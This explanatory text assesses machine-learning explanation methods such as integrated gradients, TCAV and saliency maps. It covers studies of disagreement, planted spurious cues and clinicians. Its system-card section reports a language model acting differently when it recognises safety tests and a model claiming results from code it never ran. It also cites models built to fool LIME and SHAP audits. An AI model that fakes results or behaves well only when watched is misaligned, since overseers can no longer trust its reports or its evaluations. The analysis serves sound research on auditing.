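If tests cannot settle which method is best, a user might run several and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods.

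The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both. If two top-five lists share three features, but only one is in the same position on both, feature agreement is 0.6 and rank agreement is 0.2.

They then compared six methods on four datasets:

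- In a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, and the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad. But integrated gradients and the plain gradient disagreed strongly. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.
- In a network that sorted news by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
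- On photographs, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large segments of the image. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, it was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in a feature, while integrated gradients measures the feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. Disagreement would be more worrying between methods that measure the same quantity with the same baseline, but most of these comparisons mix methods that measure different quantities. Disagreement also seems to grow with the number of features, so a correlation near zero across many thousands of noisy pixels is less serious than it sounds.

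People who have to choose between explanations seldom reason this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to about two dozen researchers and engineers. In 68% of responses, participants said that the two mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of their answers about how they resolve such conflicts, they described an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they had none.

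Agreement between two methods would not prove that their explanations are right either, because both can make the same error. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and gradient times input always assign zero contribution to a black pixel, even if the model relies on it.

A developer can even produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets the developer control during training how much explanation methods disagree. Once training has rewarded agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are accurate, though they may well be. On a linear model, for example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result as gradient times input, and both are correct.

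### A system with known equations

A better check is to explain something whose workings are already known, as Higgs and colleagues did with the Lorenz system. The sizes of the attributions matched only the reference derived from the equations for the same type of method. The signs differed less between types of method, so someone who checked only the signs could easily mistake one kind of explanation for another. Methods agreed with their own reference on 90% to 100% of the signs, and with the wrong one on 65% to 76%.

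The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance, but its attributions were often furthest from the equations where its forecasts were best. The system's path traces two lobes. Within a lobe, small errors stay small, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities. Between the lobes, where small errors grow quickly, the forecasts were somewhat worse but the attributions followed the equations more closely.

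These references describe the weather-like system, not the network. Software computes the network's gradient exactly, so where that gradient differs from the equations, the network has learned something other than the physics, and a faithful explanation should differ from them too. The experiment therefore mainly tests what the network learned. It is good evidence that accurate forecasts do not guarantee realistic dynamics, but it cannot establish how faithful each method is to the network.

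### Cues planted in the training data

Researchers can plant a cue in the training data so that they know what the model has learned to use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with models that judge age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognise dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

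To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they pasted it onto images of other classes. They called the network flawed if its answer switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared the maps with a mask that marked only the cue. For integrated gradients and the hospital tag, the similarities were:

| Network, looking at an image with the tag | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
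|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed (relies on the tag) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound (ignores the tag) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The map of the sound network marks the tag nearly as much as the map of the flawed network does, and for dogs there is hardly any difference. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly in flawed networks, with scores of 0.76 to 0.88, but it also gave false alarms in sound ones, with scores of 0.61 to 0.81. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

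A method's score in such tests depends partly on which mask the researchers treat as the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) used a simple mask and a second one that weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when slight noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the second mask, the highest of any method, but 0.075 on the simple one.

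TCAV did better than the maps when the researchers in the 2022 study tested the tag or the stripes as a concept. Its scores then separated flawed networks from sound ones with no false alarms. It was less reliable at detecting the blur, and if the analyst tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores were similar for flawed and sound networks.

### When nobody suspects the cue

An auditor who does not know about the tag may look only at images without one, and maps of those images cannot mark it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from flawed and sound networks on clean images to see whether anything else in them would raise suspicion. With integrated gradients, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, but noise alone can make maps differ, and a real auditor has no sound copy of the network for comparison. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal an unsuspected cue. They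 are probably right, though the similarity scores do not strongly support this conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a score that works for all types of explanation, and argues that some types may detect unknown cues.

The stronger evidence comes from people. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. They told one group about possible misleading cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. These are the median ratings:

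| Explanation shown | Uninformed: sound network | Uninformed: flawed network | Informed: sound network | Informed: flawed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. Uninformed participants gave it a 3 with SmoothGrad or TCAV and a 4 with no explanation, so the explanations helped them slightly. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical uninformed participant with an explanation was unsure and would not have kept the model out of use. The study did not show anyone maps from integrated gradients.

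TCAV helped informed participants by scoring the cue they suspected, but they already knew what to look for. Someone who suspects a hospital tag can more simply paste it onto other images and count how often the answer changes. This measures reliance directly, without a concept vector, and is how the researchers identified the flawed networks. TCAV is more useful when the suspected cue is hard to paste, such as a person's age or the style of a photograph.

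### Finding a shortcut and removing it

Explanations might also help repair a model automatically, without anyone reading them. Delzer and Bender tested this with small, heavily biased sets of training images. In a typical set of 1,000, only 10 images of a class broke the link between the class and the shortcut. The shortcuts included the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, the person's gender in a test of hair colour, and the tint that a hospital's equipment gave to tissue images.

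Spectral relevance analysis looks for shortcuts by making an attribution map for every image and grouping similar maps. If a network uses different strategies for different images, their maps should fall into separate groups. The method worked almost perfectly on artificial images in which the shortcut was a bright or dark background. It produced no usable groups for the gender shortcut. For the watermark shortcut, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there.

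Some of the apparent failures may have revealed features the networks really used. The method grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and faces by background colour, both of which were correlated with the labels by accident. But automatic grouping hardly ever worked. The researchers had to draw the groups by hand, knowing what they had planted, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the result. Maps that looked clear to a person did not produce better groups. Readable maps often failed on the face photographs, and messier ones succeeded on the artificial images.

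Removing a known shortcut went better. One method computes a concept vector for the shortcut and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along that vector. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits images until the network changes its answer. If an expert judges that the true class has not changed, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. These are some of the average accuracies over the four combinations of class and shortcut:

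| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Concept vector | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour tissue, tint linked to both classes | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour tissue, tint linked to one class | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

Editing images worked best in six of the nine cases, and the concept vector came second overall. This supports concept vectors, because the improvement in accuracy does not depend on whether anyone finds them convincing. However, these results used correct labels for the shortcut. With labels from spectral relevance analysis, the concept vector's accuracy on images of ovarian follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unmodified network's 72.5%. The editing method also had an advantage, because its "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data.

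### Doctors working with heat maps

Most of these participants were students, engineers or researchers looking at images of dogs. The crowdworkers who could not tell from saliency maps whether a network used captions could be expected to have even less expertise. Doctors, by contrast, are trained to read the images they see and have real decisions to make.

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested ten ophthalmologists on 1,796 photographs of the retina. (Ankur Taly is one of the inventors of integrated gradients.) The doctors graded images without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heat map from integrated gradients. These are their results for detecting moderate or worse disease:

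| Help given | Diseased cases detected | Healthy or mild cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The model helped, but nearly all of the benefit came from the predicted grades. Without the middle row, readers would have credited the heat map with a nine-point improvement when it added about one. Across all five grades, the heat map improved accuracy for patients with the disease and reduced it for patients without it. A likely reason is that the map highlights something even in a healthy eye, which can lead the doctor to see a problem there.

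A heat map could still be useful if it warned doctors when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the causes. They saw some predictions from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

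Unaided, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference of about two points that was within the range of chance. The study therefore cannot rule out a small benefit, but the heat maps clearly did not protect most clinicians from the biased model. The study used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians with a real patient might check the model more carefully.

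The choice of explanation might matter, since a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma*, gave 116 dermatologists explanations in terms of the signs that dermatologists use. Compared with predictions alone, the explanations increased the doctors' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not significantly improve their diagnoses. Trust was higher when the explanation overlapped with the doctor's own reasoning, an effect of plausibility that could do harm when the doctor and the model make the same mistake.

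## Judging explanations published in model documentation

The clinicians in these studies could at least compare a heat map with the X-ray it described. Someone who has to approve or buy a model often sees only the few explanations that the developer chose and described in the documentation.

### Model cards and cloud tools

*Model cards* are short standard documents that accompany trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed them so that people could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, partly through results reported for different groups. A card has nine sections, including intended use, training data, metrics and ethical considerations. None is for explanations of predictions, so a developer who adds a heat map or a TCAV score has to decide what to report about it.

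In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey (2019) announced the launch of Google's first model cards and an attribution tool, and warned that attributions reflect patterns a model found in its data, not fundamental relationships. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes the current tool, which offers integrated gradients, a sampling version of the Shapley value, and XRAI. XRAI runs integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline, divides the image into segments, and ranks the segments by attribution density.

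Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* is fairly candid in warning that an attribution covers a single prediction, that its meaning may change with the baseline, and that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair or sound. But some of its guidance is wrong or incomplete.

The documentation describes the tool's methods as approximations of the Shapley value that become more precise with more integration steps. More steps do bring integrated gradients closer to its own exact value, but that value can differ from the ordinary Shapley value, as it does for min(x₁, x₂).

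Google Cloud also states that an attribution shows whether the model is using a feature, but this is true only of non-zero attributions. Exact integrated gradients gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so a non-zero attribution shows that the model responds to the feature somewhere along the path. A feature the model uses can also get zero. For example, if a lending model codes men as 0 and the baseline is also 0, every man gets an attribution of zero for sex, even if the model discriminates.

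For images, Google suggests using two baselines, such as all black and all white. Each baseline gives no credit to pixels of its own colour, and averaging the two results can shift this problem to mid-grey pixels. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each unit of a pixel's brightness, and the brightness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1 with the black baseline and 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 with the white one. The average is 0, so the pixel gets no credit even though it affects the score.

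### Concept vectors in a system card

AI laboratories publish *system cards* with new language models. These are much longer than model cards, often over a hundred pages, and some include evidence from inside the model. For example, Anthropic used SAE features and attribution graphs to investigate the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

The most carefully tested example is in Anthropic's September 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence, it never did, but in over 80% it said that the situation looked like a test.

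The researchers compared the activity of SAE features in an early and a late version of the model. Several features that had become much more active on such tests seemed to represent fake or fictional content. This showed that the information was present. To find out whether the model's behaviour depended on it, they pushed the activations away from 14 vectors, one at a time, while the model responded. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were simple concept vectors, each the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real".

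| Vectors suppressed | Remarks about being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 80% | 0% |
| 14 chosen vectors | fewer with every vector | 0% to 9%, mostly 5% or less |
| 10 random SAE features | smaller reduction | 0% |

The random features make this good evidence, because if any strong disturbance had made the model misbehave, they would probably have done so too. However, the researchers matched the random features in length only to the other SAE features. They did not standardise the lengths of the four prompt-based vectors, so the control is weaker for those. They also tuned the strength of the intervention by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the text incoherent.

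Other checks gave weaker results. Suppressing the vectors led to only one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and to none in a test about financial crimes. One in 50 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 11%. In an earlier version of the model, the natural activity of the SAE features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 responses would be misaligned. The features therefore explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour, even though suppressing them can change it.

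Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors might represent good behaviour as well as awareness of tests, but thinks this unlikely because the prompts do not mention conduct. This is some reassurance, but a vector can represent more than the prompts mention. One pair contrasts a prompt telling the model it is being tested with an almost empty prompt, so the difference may also represent having been given any instruction at all. The evidence still supports Anthropic's modest conclusion that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

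### Descriptions of activations in words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a description in ordinary words. An investigating program based on Claude used the autoencoder to look for differences between the model's internal state and its text in conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning. People reviewed the results.

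In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version had won "decisively" in its runs. The model had no tools for running code. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic concludes that the model was aware its results were false.

The conversation shows that the model had no tools, so the results were false. The autoencoder's description adds evidence that the activations contained this information, which is unsurprising since it was already in the conversation. The description does not show whether the information affected the report. The autoencoder might also produce such phrases whenever a model describes a test. A useful control would be to give it activations from conversations in which the model had run the code, and count how often it still described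 a fabrication. Anthropic reports no such control in that part of the card.

Anthropic presents two examples chosen because they were interesting, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The examples are good leads for further work, but they can't be used to estimate how often the released model knowingly fabricates results. Anthropic also says that none of the patterns it found indicates significant misalignment. Knowing how often the method detects a bad motive that researchers have planted would help readers judge that claim.

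In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. "Aware" is best read as a claim that the model contains a representation of these actions as transgressive, until there is evidence that changing the representation changes the actions.

### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general requirements for explaining high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the system's output, and how to interpret that output. Annex IV requires technical documentation of the system's general logic and of measures that help users interpret its results. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear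 and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these provisions requires a particular explanation method or a test of its faithfulness.

US credit law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. Under Regulation B, a rejected applicant can get a statement of the principal reasons, and the official commentary requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. But the commentary lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. When a lender scores applicants by points, it may compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Here is an invented case:

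| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Debt | 30 | 35 | 45 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls 10 points short on income and 5 on debt, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 12 points on income and 15 on debt, so debt is the main reason. Both answers are accurate, but they use different baselines. An applicant who wants to know what kept them below the pass mark would learn more from the first comparison.

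### A reporting checklist, and what it leaves out

Since the law leaves these choices open, a reader depends on the developer to report them. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using attributions should report. They illustrate the list with a short sample report on integrated gradients:

| Item | Sample report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, output and input | ResNet-50 image classifier, score of the predicted class |
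| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the map is drawn | pixels |
| 3. Baseline | heavily blurred image |
| 4. What stands in for a missing feature | its value in the baseline |
| 5. Path or sampling method | straight line, 200 steps |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and violated | satisfies completeness, symmetry and four others |
| 7. Approximation error and randomness | error below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
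| 8. Randomisation test | passes when layers are randomised in turn |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | insertion area 0.74, maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | saturation, unnatural images along the path |

(Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly.)

Another analyst with access to the model could reproduce the attributions from the first seven items. The last three help readers judge whether to believe the attributions, but the sample shows that a completed checklist can still tell them little. It does not state whether the map shows the signs of the attributions, although item 2 asks for this and the choice can determine whether integrated gradients passes a randomisation test. The sample reports "passes" without a threshold, so the result means little. Readers also need the result for a random ranking on the same images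 to tell whether an insertion area of 0.74 is good.

None of the ten items covers how the developer chose the images on display. Sarpong and Commey do warn about deliberate deception, citing work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real data while LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations of it. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can train the model to behave differently on those inputs. A complete checklist would not necessarily expose this.

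Sarpong and Commey leave concept methods out of their scope. A TCAV score also needs a named model and output, but most of the other items, such as the baseline and the path, do not apply to it. The evidence on concept vectors suggests that a developer should also report:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Concept examples: source, number and who labelled them | a few photographs can change the score |
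| Negative examples | a different set can reverse the sign of the sensitivity |
| Layer, with results for other layers | layers sometimes contradict one another |
| How the vector was computed, and its accuracy on new examples | a classifier's direction may reflect unrelated noise |
| Similarity to vectors for related concepts | high similarity is a sign of entanglement |
| Number of runs, what changed between them, and the significance test | runs that reuse the same concept examples repeat their flaws |
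| Number of inputs, and the size of the sensitivities | the score counts only how many are positive |

Anthropic gives some of this information for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the exact prompts used to produce each concept vector. Those prompts were the basis for the discussion above of what else one of the vectors might represent.

### A procedure for the reader

A reader can assess most published explanations in six steps:

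1. **Identify the claim.** It may be that information is present in the model, that the output responds to it, that it contributed to a prediction, or that changing it would change the prediction. "Relies on" usually means the last of these.
2. **Check that the method can support the claim.** Sarpong and Commey found published papers that read an attribution as the change in the prediction if the feature rose by one unit. No standard attribution method supports that reading without further assumptions.
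3. **Look for the settings.** These include the baseline or the concept examples, and also the version of the model, because an explanation of an early version may not apply to the released one.
4. **Look for a test the explanation could have failed.** Comparing concept vectors with random directions is such a test. Checking that integrated gradients sums to the change in output is not, because that tests only the numerical integration.
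5. **Look for direct evidence.** The developer may have edited the input, or changed the model's activations, and measured what happened to the output.
6. **Ask how the developer chose the examples.** Suppose 30% of a model's heat maps highlight something they should not. Four maps chosen at random would all look clean 24% of the time, but 20 would do so less than once in a thousand times. A developer who picks from a hundred maps can always find four clean ones.

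Strong evidence at step 5 makes some of the other steps less important. For example, if the developer pasted a ruler onto photographs and the model's answers changed, readers don't need to know which layer a concept vector came from.

When two explanations in a document disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both explain the same output in terms of the same features. The next things to compare are the baselines and the approximation errors. Readers need to look for another cause of the disagreement only if these also match.

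### An invented model-card entry

Imagine a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. Its model card contains this sentence: "The model relies on lesion texture (TCAV 0.92) and not on rulers; see heatmaps."

The statement "The model relies on lesion texture (TCAV 0.92)" implies that changing the texture would change the model's predictions, but TCAV measures only the response to a very small step inside the network. A score of 0.92 means at most that, at some layer, a step along a vector labelled "texture" raised the melanoma score for 92% of the photographs tested. If that was 46 out of 50 photographs, the true share could plausibly be from 81% to 98%.

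Even that reading might be wrong. At the last layer before the class scores, a single TCAV run can only give 0 or 1, so an average of 0.92 could mean that 23 of 25 runs gave 1 and two gave 0. The average would then describe how stable the vector was across runs, not 92% of the photographs. The vector could also represent colour, if the most textured lesions were also the darkest.

To test the claim, the developer could smooth out the texture of the lesions in a random sample of melanoma photographs, keeping the lesions' colour and outline. For comparison, the developer would smooth an equally large patch of healthy skin in the same photographs. If smoothing the lesions lowered the score much more than smoothing the skin, this would show that the model relies on the lesions' texture. If both edits lowered the score equally, the cause could be that the photographs looked edited.

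The card gives no figure to support the words "and not on rulers." The developer may have found a TCAV score for rulers that did not differ significantly from 0.5, but failing to detect a response does not show that there is none. A very low score would not support the claim either, because it would mean that rulers usually lower the melanoma score, which is also a form of reliance. In the melanoma network of Nicolson and colleagues, the response to rulers changed sign between layers.

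The direct test is to add rulers to photographs without them and count how often the network's answer changes. If it changes in none of 300 randomly chosen photographs, the developer can be 95% confident that it would change in fewer than 1% of similar ones. The sample should include extra borderline cases, since a ruler is most likely to change the answer in those. The developer should also run the test on a network trained to rely on rulers, to confirm that the added rulers are realistic enough to have an effect.

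**"See heatmaps."** The card does not name the method, the baseline or how the developer chose the photographs. If the maps come from integrated gradients and the lesions are bright, the pixels there contributed to the change in score from the baseline. The model could be relying on the lesion's texture, colour or border shape, since all three are in the same place. If a ruler in the photograph is dark on the map, the model may still be using it, because integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black markings no attribution. A bright ruler would not establish that the model relies on it either, since maps can highlight an irrelevant tag even when the network does not depend on it.

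The developer could test whether the maps are informative by adding up the attributions inside the ruler in a random sample of photographs, both for this network and for the one trained to rely on rulers. If the two networks' totals overlap heavily, the maps cannot support the claim.

After these experiments, the developer could replace the sentence with something like this (the figures are invented): "Smoothing the lesion's texture in 500 random melanoma photographs lowered the predicted probability of melanoma by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.04 for smoothing nearby skin. Adding a ruler to 500 other photographs changed the answer in 2." The new entry doesn't need a TCAV score or a heat map, although either could have helped the developer choose what to test. It is also more accurate about rulers, since adding them did change two answers.

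### Is an imperfect explanation better than none?

One argument for publishing imperfect explanations is that omitting them can mislead readers more. Anthropic could truthfully have reported only that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 scenarios, but readers would not have learned that this result depended partly on the model recognising the tests. Evidence from inside the model, though imperfect, revealed that dependence. Publishing the method also lets outsiders find its weaknesses. In the study of dog-breed classifiers, TCAV scores did help participants reject a flawed model when they had been warned about misleading cues.

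The main argument against publishing explanations is that they can increase trust without improving decisions, as they did for dermatologists. Readers of a model card are less able to check an explanation than a doctor with a patient, because the card may give them nothing to compare it with. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators more than the people affected by a model's outputs. Those people can rarely rerun an analysis. Warnings also tend to get separated from the explanations they apply to. Google's list of limitations is on a separate web page, so a heat map copied into a model card doesn't include it.

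A developer needs stronger evidence to publish an explanation that dismisses a concern than one that raises it. If a doubtful explanation suggests that a model may rely on rulers in images, and this is wrong, the likely result is an unnecessary test. If it suggests that the model does not rely on them, people may skip a test that would have revealed the problem. A developer who has not tested for reliance on rulers would help readers more by saying so than by showing them four heat maps in which no rulers are highlighted.
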